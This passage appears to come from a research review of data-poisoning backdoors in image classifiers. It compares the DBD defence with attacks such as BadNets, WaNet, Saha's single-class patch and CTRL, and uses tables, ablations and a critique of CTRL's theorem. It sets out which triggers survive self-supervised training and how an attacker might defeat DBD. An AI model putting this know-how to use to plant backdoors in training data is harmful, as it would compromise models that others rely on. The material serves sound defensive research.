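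This is why DBD can discard half of its labels. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, MixMatch had an error rate of 6.24%, compared with 4.17% for the same network trained on all 50,000. With only 250 labels, its error rate was 11.08%. But those labels were chosen at random, while DBD keeps the ones on which its classifier had the lowest loss.

MixMatch can also work directly against the backdoor. Once the stamped frog has lost its label, the model guesses a new one. If the guess is "frog", the model trains on a picture with the square in its corner and the label "frog", the opposite of what the attacker wanted. If the model already responds to the square, it will guess "cat" and training will strengthen the backdoor. The third stage therefore amplifies the result of the first two. It also removes some protection, because the encoder is no longer frozen and the original MixMatch uses only flips and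 crops, without SimCLR's colour distortion and blur.

### Main results

Huang and colleagues tested DBD with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on a subset of ImageNet with 30 classes, 38,939 training images and 1,500 test images. They poisoned 5% of the training images, except in the label-consistent attack, where they poisoned 2.5%, or a quarter of the target class.

| Dataset | Attack | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, DBD | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, DBD |
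|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 94.92% | 92.41% | 100% | 0.96% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 94.14% | 92.18% | 98.25% | 1.73% |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 94.29% | 91.20% | 98.64% | 0.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | Label-consistent | 94.82% | 91.45% | 99.19% | 0.34% |
| ImageNet subset | BadNets | 80.23% | 80.99% | 90.49% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet subset | Blended | 82.07% | 81.63% | 95.57% | 0.16% |
| ImageNet subset | WaNet | 80.98% | 82.05% | 96.22% | 0.33% |

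These success rates are about as low as they can go. Even a model with no backdoor would score slightly above zero, because it mistakes some frogs and dogs for cats. A CIFAR-10 model with 92.41% accuracy gets 7.59% of its test images wrong. If those mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 0.84% of the images from other classes would be assigned to any given class. The 0.96% for BadNets is only slightly higher.

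The defence lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2 to 3.5 points. The small gains on ImageNet mean little, since 0.76 points on 1,500 test images is about 11 images. The ImageNet attacks were strong, though. With WaNet's default 4-by-4 grid, the attack succeeded only 6.87% of the time on ImageNet without a defence, even at twice the default warping strength, so the group switched to a much finer grid.

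DBD produced similar figures with a different network on a third dataset, photographs of 30 people's faces, where it cut attack success rates from between 88% and 99% to at most 0.17%. On CIFAR-10, it kept the success rate between 0.51% and 1.41% in tests that placed the BadNets patch in five positions and varied its size from one pixel to a 4-by-4 square.

Other defences did worse overall, including some that were given clean data. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a likely trigger from the finished model and trains the model to ignore it. Huang's group gave it a clean labelled subset equal to 5% of the training set. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, it kept accuracy at 94.25%, higher than DBD, and the attack success rate was 2.33%, but against WaNet the success rate was still 98.52%. ShrinkPad, which needs no clean images, shrinks each test picture slightly and pads the edge. It lowered the success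 rate to 10.34% for BadNets but only to 85.59% for WaNet.

### What each stage contributes

The pipeline has many parts, and any of them could explain its success, so the most informative experiment in the paper is the ablation. Huang's group removed or replaced one part at a time on CIFAR-10. The figures are attack success rates.

| Version | BadNets | Blended | Label-consistent | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
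| No defence | 100% | 98.25% | 99.19% | 98.64% |
| DBD with an encoder trained on the labels | 100% | 99.93% | 98.50% | 98.40% |
| Frozen SimCLR encoder, classifier trained with ordinary cross-entropy | 5.20% | 12.19% | 5.87% | 9.48% |
| Frozen SimCLR encoder, classifier trained with symmetric cross-entropy | 5.12% | 6.24% | 5.43% | 7.08% |
| The same, with the classifier then tuned on the low-loss half | 4.02% | 3.70% | 1.44% | 5.87% |
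| Full DBD | 0.96% | 1.73% | 0.34% | 0.39% |

DBD gives no protection when its encoder is trained on the labels, even with the filter and MixMatch still in place. The likely reason is that such an encoder has already learned the trigger and grouped the stamped pictures into a cluster of their own. The classifier can then label that cluster "cat" without affecting how it labels clean frogs, so the stamped pictures get a low loss and the filter keeps their false labels.

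Training a classifier with ordinary cross-entropy on the frozen SimCLR encoder is the most direct test of the idea behind the approach. This version does not filter the labels, so the classifier trains on all 2,500 false ones and could exploit any consistent trace of the square in the features. The BadNets success rate still falls from 100% to 5.20%, so the encoder accounts for nearly all of the protection.

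Some of that remaining 5% is probably not due to a backdoor either. The frozen encoder is much less accurate than the full system, at around 82%, so it makes more ordinary mistakes. If these were spread evenly, about 2% of images from other classes would be assigned to each wrong class. The share may be higher for the target class, cat, which Wang, Ma and colleagues found to be one of the hardest CIFAR-10 classes to tell apart from the others. Separating ordinary mistakes from the backdoor's effect would require measuring how often the same classifier labels clean images from other classes as cats.

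Blended is the exception, with the highest attack success rate for the frozen encoder at 12.19%. That rate falls by about half when the symmetric loss replaces the ordinary one. Overall accuracy barely changes, so fewer ordinary mistakes cannot explain the drop. Some trace of the cartoon, which cropping cannot remove, seems to have reached the features, and the classifier trained with the ordinary loss seems to have learned to use it. For BadNets, the choice of loss changed the success rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

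Tuning the classifier on the low-loss half reduces the success rates further but lowers accuracy, because it discards half of the images along with their labels. MixMatch uses those images again, which brings accuracy back above 91% and reduces the success rates to between 0.34% and 1.73%. Part of this last reduction must come from the model making fewer mistakes of every kind.

Huang's group do not report results for a supervised encoder trained with SimCLR's augmentations, so neither their ablation nor their t-SNE maps show whether the missing labels or the stronger augmentations protect the encoder.

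### Replacing SimCLR

Huang's group argue that any self-supervised method should work if it gives similar features to pictures that look alike. They replaced SimCLR with BYOL and with MoCo v2, and left the rest of DBD unchanged.

| First stage | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 0.96% | 1.73% | 0.39% | 0.34% |
| MoCo v2 | 1.21% | 0.24% | 1.30% | 0.19% |
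| BYOL | 0.82% | 0.51% | 1.28% | 0.17% |

Clean accuracy stayed between 90% and 93% throughout. The BYOL row is the most useful because nothing in BYOL's loss pushes stamped images apart, so the defence evidently does not depend on that push. All three methods train an encoder to match two heavily altered views of one picture, so the results are compatible with the defence working mainly because augmentation damages the stamp. They provide little evidence about self-supervised methods that learn in some other way. The comparison also covered only the finished models, and the later stages could hide differences between the encoders.

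The symmetric loss could also be replaced. With two other losses designed to handle wrong labels, attack success rates stayed between 0.14% and 1.51%.

Differences of a point or so in these tables are not worth interpreting. The group's released code, SCLBD's *DBD*, comes with a second set of results for two of the attacks. The BadNets result is 0.88%, almost the same as in the paper, but the Blended result is 0.31% instead of 1.73%.

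### Higher poisoning rates and other groups' tests

Huang and colleagues raised the poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 to as much as 20% and report that DBD still prevented the backdoor while keeping accuracy high. This is a severe test because, if the 10,000 stamped images all come from other classes, two-thirds of the images labelled "cat" show something else. The filter can still succeed in principle, because 40,000 clean images remain and it needs only 25,000.

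In *BackdoorBench*, however, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that the attack success rate under DBD rose with the poisoning rate in most cases. This large comparison of attacks and defences, whose lead author also worked on DBD, covers poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10% on a slightly different network. Wu's group attribute the rise to the filter, which is likely to miss more poisoned images when there are more of them.

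Researchers with a competing defence, who had no incentive to overstate DBD's performance, have confirmed its main results at poisoning rates of about 5%. *Training with More Confidence* (2022) reports how DBD performed against six attacks on CIFAR-10. DBD cut attack success rates from at least 83% to between 0.95% and 1.96%, and accuracy fell by 2.3 to 3.7 points. Two of the six attacks do not appear in Huang's main tables. One uses an image filter as its trigger, and the other, SIG, adds a faint pattern across whole images of the target class and keeps their labels.

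In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested DBD with a smaller network and a poisoning rate of 10%. DBD reduced the attack success rate to 1.76% for BadNets and 5.12% for Blended, which again remained the more successful attack. Accuracy was close to 87%, compared with about 90% without a defence. On a CIFAR-10 training set with no poisoned images, however, DBD reached only 70.10% accuracy, compared with 91.19% for ordinary training. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the filter, which treats part of the data as poisoned even when all of it is clean. That can't be the full explanation, because DBD also deletes half of the labels when the dataset is poisoned, yet its accuracy was much higher there. DBD has also failed outright in at least one other group's test.

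### Why the label-consistent attack fails

DBD's success against the label-consistent attack is harder to explain than its other successes. The poisoned pictures are real cats with correct labels, so the explanation that a stamped frog sits among other frogs in feature space does not apply. Huang's group suggest that the adversarial perturbations are responsible. They make each cat resemble another class to a network, and that class varies from cat to cat. The poisoned pictures would then be scattered through feature space, much as stamped frogs and ships are, and the label "cat" would look wrong on them.

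If this explanation were right, the perturbed cats should have conspicuously high losses, which can be checked against the group's own filtering figures. Among the 375 images labelled "cat" with the highest losses, 43% were poisoned, compared with 25% of the class as a whole. Under BadNets, all of the top 375 were poisoned, compared with a third of the class. The perturbed cats therefore stand out somewhat, but far less than the stamped frogs do. The filter reduces their number to 13 only by discarding a great many clean images as well.

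A nearly opposite explanation is also possible. Turner and colleagues computed their perturbations against a separately trained network, so the perturbations may not fool a SimCLR encoder to the same degree. If the encoder still represents a perturbed cat image as a cat, the classifier can learn the label without relying on the square. The attack then amounts to stamping the square on ordinary cat images, which hardly works. This would explain the 5.87% success rate with the frozen encoder before any filtering. The moderately raised losses suggest that both explanations may be partly right. If the second matters more, an attacker could restore the attack by computing perturbations against a self-supervised encoder.

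### An attack designed against DBD

All the attacks so far were designed to fool ordinary supervised training. Huang and colleagues also tried one that takes DBD into account. Their imagined attacker has the entire clean dataset, trains an encoder on it as DBD would, and then searches for a trigger that makes poisoned images form a cluster of their own:

$$\min_{t}\;\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{x} d\big(g(G(x;t)),\,\bar g'\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} d\big(\bar g',\,\bar g_i\big)$$

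Here $t$ is the trigger, $g$ is the attacker's encoder and $G(x;t)$ is the image $x$ with the trigger added. The first term is the average distance $d$ from the $M$ poisoned images to their own centre $\bar g'$ in feature space, and making it small draws these images together. The second term is the average distance from $\bar g'$ to the centres $\bar g_i$ of the $K$ classes, and making it large moves the poisoned images away from the classes. The trigger could cover the whole image and did not have to be hard to see.

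The attack succeeded 99.70% of the time without a defence and 1.02% of the time against DBD, where clean accuracy was 93.21%. Huang's group think the attack failed because the attacker fitted the trigger to one encoder, while the defender trains a new one from a different random starting point.

If so, the result shows a weakness in this attack more than a strength in the defence. An attacker could fit the trigger to several encoders at once, so that it does not depend on the quirks of one. The formula also scores each poisoned image without SimCLR's random crops and colour changes, so it does not favour triggers that survive these augmentations, which are probably the main obstacle. And it moves the poisoned images away from every class, including cats. An attacker might do better to move them towards the cats, where the label "cat" would fit and the filter would therefore keep it.

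If the people who built a defence try once to break it and fail, that is weak evidence that it is secure, since anyone else might still succeed. Wu and colleagues observe that when a defence relies on one observation, someone usually soon publishes an attack for which that observation doesn't hold. By 2022 other researchers had already published attacks on self-supervised learning itself. Huang's group cite three of them but did not test DBD against any, on the grounds that such attackers need control over more than the training data.

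## The view that contrastive learning can bind a trigger to a class

At least one attack published by then needs only poisoned training images. It differs from BadNets in which images the attacker alters. In the CIFAR-10 example, the square appears on images from the nine classes other than cats, and only the false labels connect it with cats. An attacker who expects the defender to discard the labels can put the square only on cats instead, and an encoder could then learn the association from the images alone.

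Contrastive learning trains an encoder to produce similar features for two views of the same image, a property known as invariance. This discourages the encoder from representing a trigger that crops often cut off, but encourages it to represent one that survives in both views. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022) argue in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* that invariance may be "the very reason making SSL [self-supervised learning] highly susceptible to backdoor attacks".

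### A patch on half of one class

In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021), the attacker posts altered pictures online and hopes that someone will collect them into a large unlabelled dataset. The attacker knows nothing about the network that will be trained on them. Checking the dataset by hand would take about as much work as labelling it, so the pictures are likely to go unnoticed.

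Saha's group tested the attack on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with about 1,300 training images per class. They picked a target class and pasted a small coloured patch at a random position on half of its images, about 650 images or 0.5% of the dataset. They trained an encoder on all the images without labels, froze it, and trained a linear classifier on 1% of the images, using only unpatched, correctly labelled ones. They then pasted the patch on the 5,000 validation images and counted false positives, meaning images of other classes that the classifier assigned to the target class. They repeated the test for ten target classes, each with its own patch.

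The group compared six ways of training the encoder. Three match views of an image: BYOL, MoCo v2, and MSF, which extends BYOL by also pulling an image towards its nearest neighbours in feature space. The other three train the network to put shuffled pieces of an image back in order (Jigsaw), recognise how far an image has been rotated (RotNet), or fill in the hidden parts of an image (masked autoencoder, or MAE).

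| Method | Matches views | Clean accuracy without poisoning | False positives, clean encoder | False positives, poisoned encoder | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | yes | 49.9% | 23 | 461 | 9% |
| BYOL | yes | 60.0% | 15 | 1,442 | 29% |
| MSF | yes | 59.0% | 13 | 830 | 17% |
| Jigsaw | no | 19.2% | 47 | 58 | 1% |
| RotNet | no | 20.3% | 49 | 63 | 1% |
| MAE | no | 64.2% | 13 | 82 | 2% |

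The last column divides the false positives by the 4,950 validation images from other classes, and guessing would give 1%. These figures are averages, and the results varied widely between target classes. With BYOL, the classifier mistook 3,682 patched images for gas masks, a success rate of 74%, but only 289 for vacuum cleaners. With MSF, the count ranged from 14 to 2,520. Each class had its own patch, so it is unclear whether the class or the patch caused the differences.

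The classifier in these tests was trained without patched images or false labels, so a defender who trained the classifier only on a clean labelled subset would still have a backdoor in the encoder. Using more clean labels made the backdoor stronger. When Saha's group trained the classifier on 10% of the images, the average success rate rose to 12% for MoCo v2, 38% for BYOL and 30% for MSF. A classifier that recognises the target class better presumably also recognises triggered images that resemble it.

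On the full ImageNet dataset, the group patched every picture of a Rottweiler, 0.1% of the training images. The classifier then mistook 1,013 of about 50,000 patched images for Rottweilers, compared with 52 with a clean encoder. The other most common wrong answers were also breeds of dog, such as Doberman. The encoder was trained without labels to separate one class from the next, so it had apparently linked the patch to Rottweilers' appearance, which other dogs largely share. In a second test, the group patched a tenth of the images in each of ten classes of cat, from Persian cats to jaguars, and the three most common wrong answers were all domestic cats.

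### Why the patch goes with the class

Saha and colleagues suggest that the patch is easy to learn because it always looks the same, while the animals around it vary, so the encoder becomes good at detecting it. Because the patch appears only on the target class, the encoder also treats it as part of that class's usual context, much as it might associate water with ships. At test time, the patch alone is enough to suggest the class.

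If this view is right, a patch scattered over many classes should not bind to any of them. The group tested this by patching a random 5% of the training images and training MoCo v2 on the resulting dataset. Accuracy on patched images averaged 41.7% over five patches, compared with 46.6% for a clean encoder, and one patch accounted for most of the drop. The attack on a single class had reduced accuracy by about as much with a tenth as many poisoned images.

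This experiment largely reconciles the two sides. Once the defender discards the labels, label-changing poisoning looks much like the scattered patch. In the CIFAR-10 example, any association would even be with the wrong classes, since the square appears on every class except cats. Huang's results for BadNets, Blended and WaNet are therefore compatible with Saha's, and they provide little evidence about an attacker who alters only the target class. Among the attacks in Huang's main tables, only the label-consistent one does that, and its perturbations target supervised networks.

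The attack's success also depends on how much of the data is poisoned. When Saha's group patched every image of the target class, which make up 1% of ImageNet-100, the average number of false positives for MoCo v2 rose from 461 to 1,683, a success rate of 34%. At 0.05%, or roughly 65 images, the poisoned encoder did hardly any worse than a clean one.

Another possible explanation is that the patch sometimes survives in only one of the two views. The encoder would then have to match a patched view to an unpatched view of the target class, which might lead it to treat the patch and the class as equivalent. Saha and colleagues tested this by giving MoCo v2 a patched image for one view and the clean original for the other. The average number of false positives fell to 52, so their attack evidently needs the patch in both views.

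The result makes sense because both views in that test also showed the target class. The encoder could match them using the animal, and responding to the patch just made the match worse. The result does not rule out other attacks that put the trigger in only one view. For instance, the attack in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses composite pictures in which one crop is likely to show only the trigger and the other only an object of the target class.

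### Methods that do not match views

The attack had little effect on Jigsaw, RotNet or the masked autoencoder, and Saha and colleagues suspect this is because none of them pulls two views of an image together. The evidence from Jigsaw and RotNet is weak because their classifiers were right only about 20% of the time, and an encoder that barely recognises Rottweilers can hardly associate a patch with them. With 10% of the labels, their accuracy rose to 36% and 40% while their false positives stayed at the level of a clean encoder, which partly answers this objection.

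The masked autoencoder is a better comparison because it was more accurate than BYOL. But it does poorly with a frozen encoder and few labels, so the group fine-tuned the whole network on the clean labelled images, which may have weakened the backdoor. They say they cannot tell whether the fine-tuning or the training task explains the difference. In a later experiment with SimCLR and a different trigger, Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning the whole network reduced the attack success rate only from 86.3% to 71.7%. If masked autoencoders behave similarly, fine-tuning explains only part of the difference, and the training task may also matter. DBD's comparison of self-supervised methods doesn't test this, because all three methods match views.

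### CTRL and the alignment argument

A patch is a poor trigger for an attacker who wants it to appear in both views, since a crop can miss it. Li and colleagues looked for a trigger that augmentation would rarely remove. Their attack, CTRL, adds a faint, repeating colour pattern to the whole image, so every crop contains some of it. The pattern is hard to see because people notice changes in colour less than changes in brightness. The attacker adds it to a small number of target-class images and does not need to know how the defender will train the encoder.

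They explain the attack with a short calculation. Let $x$ be a clean picture of a cat, $r$ the trigger and $x_*$ the picture with the trigger added. The calculation assumes that the encoder $f$ represents the combination as a mixture of the two,

$$f(x_*) = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,f(r),$$

where $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, is the trigger's share. A plus sign marks the second view of the same image. Multiplying out the similarity of the two views gives

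$$f(x_*)\cdot f(x_*^+) = (1-\alpha)^2 f(x)\cdot f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(r)\cdot f(r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\big[f(x)\cdot f(r^+) + f(r)\cdot f(x^+)\big].$$

Contrastive learning trains the encoder to make the left side large. The first term on the right grows when the encoder gives the cat similar features in both views, and the second grows when it does the same for the trigger. The bracket compares the trigger's features with the cat's. Increasing it would move the trigger's features towards those of cats, which Li's group call entanglement.

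Suppose the trigger's share is one half, the two views are identical, and the features of the trigger and the cat are perpendicular unit vectors. The right side is then 0.25 + 0.25 + 0, or 0.5. If the trigger had the same features as the cat, the result would be 1. Training could therefore raise the score by making the trigger's features more like the cat's, which would also make the features of a frog image with the trigger somewhat more like the cat's.

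The group turn this into a theorem. They assume that the two views of a triggered image have a similarity of at least $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is small. The first two products on the right cannot exceed 1, so the bracket must supply the rest, which requires

$$f(x)\cdot f(r) \ge 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

They also assume that images from different classes are perpendicular on average. A triggered frog $\tilde{x}_*$ then gets all its resemblance to cats from the trigger, and

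$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\tilde{x}_*)\cdot f(x)\big] \ge \alpha - \frac{\varepsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and equal shares for frog and trigger, the average similarity between a triggered frog and a cat is at least 0.4.

### Problems with the calculation

The mixing assumption is strong. Li and colleagues say it holds approximately for encoders with "linear mixability", and refer to mixup, a method that trains networks on blends of images, but standard SimCLR does not train on blends. Although CTRL's pattern adds to the pixel values in nearly the same way for every image, a deep network does not necessarily turn a sum of pixels into a sum of features.

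Even if the assumption holds, the conclusion does not follow for a loss that uses cosine similarity, as SimCLR's does. In the example with perpendicular features, the mixture has a length of about 0.71. Both views have the same features, so their cosine similarity is 0.5 divided by 0.71 squared, which is 1. This is the maximum, so training gains nothing by moving the trigger towards the cat. The score of 0.5 was low only because the mixture was short, and cosine similarity ignores length.

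The theorem assumes that the product for two views is almost 1, which comes close to requiring the mixture to have length 1 as well. An average of two lists of length 1 has length 1 only if the lists are identical, so that requirement would already assume the conclusion that the trigger and the cat have the same features.

Cosine similarity rewards features that stay consistent across views. Two crops of a cat may show different parts of it, while CTRL's pattern is nearly the same in both, so an encoder can improve the match by giving the pattern more weight. This supports Saha's idea that an unchanging trigger is easy to learn. It explains why the encoder would detect the trigger, but not why it would embed a frog image containing the trigger near images of cats.

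Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, object that the argument also ignores how contrastive learning separates images. The loss pushes triggered cats apart because they are different images, which should weaken any feature they all share. In their SimCLR runs on CIFAR-10, neither Saha's patch nor CTRL's pattern brought triggered images very close to the target class, and they then designed a trigger that does. If the push were the main obstacle, attacks should work better against BYOL, whose loss has no negative pairs to push apart. The evidence for this is mixed. Saha's patch did work better against BYOL than against MoCo v2, but in Li's tests on CIFAR-10, CTRL succeeded less often against BYOL than against SimCLR.

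### How often CTRL works

The calculation is best read as motivation for CTRL, and the evidence for entanglement comes from experiments. Li and colleagues poisoned 1% of each training set, trained an encoder without labels, and then trained a small classifier on 50 clean, correctly labelled images per class. SimSiam, one of the methods they compared, resembles BYOL but has no slowly updated second network. The table gives attack success rates.

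| Trigger | Dataset | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% |
| CTRL | CIFAR-100 | 68.8% | 42.3% | 83.9% |
| CTRL | ImageNet-100 | 20.4% | 37.9% | 39.2% |
| Patch at random positions | CIFAR-10 | 33.2% | 46.2% | 53.1% |
| Patch at random positions | CIFAR-100 | 4.2% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| Patch at random positions | ImageNet-100 | 10.2% | 7.6% | 5.5% |
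| Patch in a fixed corner | CIFAR-10 | 10.5% | 11.2% | 10.7% |
| Patch in a fixed corner | CIFAR-100 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Patch in a fixed corner | ImageNet-100 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

These figures include triggered images that already belong to the target class, so a model with no backdoor scores about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on the datasets with 100 classes. The patch in a fixed corner scored no higher than this baseline on any dataset.

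The failure of the corner patch is good evidence for the defenders' side, because the attacker had put the patch only on the target class, the most favourable arrangement for linking the two. The patch in the middle of the picture reached 33.2% with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, and the corner patch 10.5%. Training used no labels in either attack, so the missing labels cannot explain the difference. The likely reason is that crops cut off a corner more often than the middle. Much of the defence's effect therefore seems to come from augmentation, as the theory suggested.

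The datasets also differ in how much of the target class the attacker altered. One per cent of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, a tenth of a class. In CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, 1% is the size of a whole class. Poisoning that much would be hard for an attacker who has to slip images into someone else's dataset. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, halving the poisoning rate to 0.5% reduced CTRL's success rate to just under 50%.

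The paper's abstract gives a success rate of at least 99%. The introduction links this figure to CIFAR-10, but the highest CIFAR-10 rate in the table is 85.3%. The difference comes from the strength of the trigger at test time. An attacker needs a faint pattern in the training images to avoid notice, but can use a stronger one later. In the table, the pattern was twice as strong at test time as in training. In a separate test with SimCLR, the success rate was 36% when the two strengths were equal and 99% when the test pattern was five times as strong. Another table in the paper gives 67.3% for what appears to be the equal-strength case, so the results vary a good deal between runs or settings.

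Success rates in the paper also varied with the network design, from 38.3% to 79.8% across three alternatives to ResNet-18. For SimCLR, the rate ranged from 31.2% to 85.3% when the only change was which images of the target class carried the trigger.

Later studies repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 with 1% poisoning. They include Li's follow-up, *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023), and a comparison in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

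| CTRL on CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, original study | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% | not tested |
| Li and colleagues, follow-up | 98.3% | 61.5% | not tested | 89.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | 32.2% | 23.9% | 34.8% | not tested |
| Dai and colleagues | 97.9% | about 66% | 93.2% | about 10% (MoCo v2) |

The groups trained their encoders differently. With SimCLR, Sun's classifier was about 90% accurate on clean images, compared with roughly 80% in the other studies. On ImageNet-100, Dai and colleagues found that neither CTRL nor Saha's patch did much better than chance. Contrastive learning clearly can bind this trigger to a class, but a success rate measured in one setting doesn't reliably predict the rate in another.

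### Measuring entanglement

Li and colleagues also tested directly whether triggered images lie among images of the target class. Their entanglement ratio is the average share of a triggered image's nearest neighbours that belong to that class:

$$\text{ER} = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathbb{E}_{x_*}\Big[\,\text{number of } x^+ \in \mathcal{N}_K(x_*) \text{ with } c(x^+) = t\,\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_K(x_*)$ is the set of the $K$ clean views closest to the triggered image $x_*$ in feature space, $c(x^+)$ is the class of the view $x^+$, and $t$ is the target class. The group added the trigger to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from all classes and compared each with 80,000 views of clean images, using $K = 100$. If the target class is cat, a triggered frog image with 60 cat views among its 100 nearest neighbours has a ratio of 60%. The average ratio came close to 100% at suitable trigger strengths.

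The follow-up study started instead from clean images of the target class, treated triggered images as an extra class, and counted how many neighbours came from each class. Triggered images were about as rare among these neighbours as images of any other class after supervised training, but much more common after contrastive training. For MoCo on CIFAR-100, they made up about 31% of the neighbours, the same share as clean images of the target class. The earlier measure is more convincing in one respect, because its triggered images came from every class. Triggered images made from the target class would lie near its clean images even without a backdoor.

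In Huang's t-SNE maps, supervised training separated the triggered images from the rest, while SimCLR mixed them with their true classes. Here too, supervised training keeps triggered images apart, and the classifier then gives two separate clusters the same label. Contrastive training again mixes them with ordinary images, but with those of the class that the attacker chose. The follow-up study therefore predicts that DBD's filter will miss such images, because a triggered cat correctly labelled "cat" lies among other cats and its label matches theirs.

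Li and colleagues explain the mixing without the earlier algebra. The cat in each poisoned picture links it to clean cat pictures, and the trigger links the poisoned pictures to one another. At test time, a picture of a frog with the trigger resembles the poisoned cat pictures, which resemble the clean ones. This account is close to the overlap theory of why images of a class end up together, except that the trigger supplies an extra link. It also explains why scattering a trigger over many classes does not work, since the trigger is then linked to all of them.

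The follow-up study also trained classifiers on features taken from different depths of a poisoned SimCLR encoder. With features from an early layer, clean accuracy was 64.5% and the attack success rate was 15.2%. With features from the final layer, they were 83.1% and 86.4%. The backdoor thus develops alongside the features used to recognise objects. If the encoder had simply learned to detect a colour pattern in its early layers and linked that pattern to the class, one would expect the attack to succeed at a much earlier layer.

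The contrastive loss falls at about the same pace for poisoned and clean images, whereas the supervised loss falls much faster for poisoned ones. Li's group take this as another sign of entanglement, but it is weaker evidence than the neighbour counts. Since a shared trigger does not help to tell one poisoned image from another, the contrastive loss would probably fall slowly even if the trigger had not bound to a class.

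### When the trigger is too strong

If poisoned images must contain recognisable cats to connect the trigger with the class, a trigger that makes the cat unrecognisable should fail. Li and colleagues increased the strength of CTRL's pattern and found that the attack success rate under contrastive learning rose to about 100% and then dropped sharply. The entanglement ratio followed a similar curve. In supervised training, the success rate rose to about 100% and stayed there, because the label connected the trigger with the class even if the cat was no longer recognisable.

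They also estimated how much information the features of a triggered image retained about the features of the clean original. Under supervised training, this quantity quickly dropped to its minimum, so the network was relying almost entirely on the trigger. Under contrastive learning, it declined gradually, and the attack worked best while some of the original content remained. They trained the supervised networks for 20 epochs and the contrastive ones for 500 so that both would reach similar accuracy. The two groups of networks therefore differed in training length as well as in the use of labels.

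A patch at random positions shows the same rise and fall on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide.

| Width of patch in pixels | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 57.0% | 34.6% | 45.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 65.6% | 64.3% |
| 15 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 20 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The theorem behind CTRL gives a lower bound on entanglement that follows the same pattern, rising and then falling as the trigger's share grows. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 0.04 at a share of 0.1, reaches 0.55 at 0.8, and drops below zero at 0.95. But entanglement may still be high when its lower bound falls, so the evidence for the decline comes from the measurements.

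Success rates near zero are lower than the 10% that a model without a backdoor would score. With a large patch, the classifier mislabels even cats. The triggered images have probably formed a separate group, and a classifier trained only on clean images assigns that group to some other class. In DBD, the classifier also learns from the poisoned images and their labels. A separate group of heavily patched cats would be labelled "cat" in that training data, so a trigger too strong for these attacks might still work against DBD.

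## Which triggers survive training without labels

Huang's group and Li's group both trained SimCLR encoders on poisoned copies of CIFAR-10, froze them and trained a classifier on top. Huang's group concluded that this method nearly removes backdoors, while Li's group concluded that it leaves models vulnerable to them. But their attacks differed in four ways: whether the trigger survives augmentation, whether the altered images come from one class or many, how much of the target class the attacker altered, and whether the attacker expected the defender to discard the labels.

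| Attack | Trigger after augmentation | Images carrying it | Share of target class altered | Aimed at unlabelled training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch (Huang) | crops can remove it | other classes | none | no | 5.20% |
| Blended cartoon (Huang) | part stays in every crop | other classes | none | no | 12.19% |
| Label-consistent patch (Huang) | crops can remove it | target class | 25% | no | 5.87% |
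| Patch in a fixed corner (Li) | crops can remove it | target class | 10% | yes | 10.5% |
| Patch at random positions (Li) | crops remove it less often | target class | 10% | yes | 33.2% |
| CTRL pattern (Li) | stays in every crop | target class | 10% | yes | 85.3% |

Li's and Huang's groups measure attack success differently, so a model with no backdoor scores about 10% by Li's measure and perhaps 2% by Huang's. Allowing for that difference, small fixed patches performed poorly in both groups' experiments, even when the attacker put them on a single class and expected the model to be trained without labels. In the two attacks that clearly worked, the trigger often survived cropping and appeared on only one class.

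The third difference is the share of the target class that is altered, which is not obvious from the poisoning rate. If an attack alters images from only one of $K$ equally sized classes, that share is $K$ times the poisoning rate.

### One class or many

The experiments in the table differ in several ways at once. In *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) come much closer to changing one thing at a time. They put a small patch on 6% of the CIFAR-10 images used to train a SimCLR encoder, then trained a classifier on clean labels. When they chose the images to patch at random, the classifier assigned at most 14.9% of triggered images to any one wrong class. When they put the same patch on the same number of images, all from a single class, the figure was 95.3% or 99.6%, depending on the class.

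The random version resembles a BadNets attack without its labels, so its failure supports Huang's result. But the encoder may still have responded to the patch, since accuracy was 68.5% on patched images and 86.9% on clean ones. Some of that loss may come from the patch covering part of a very small image.

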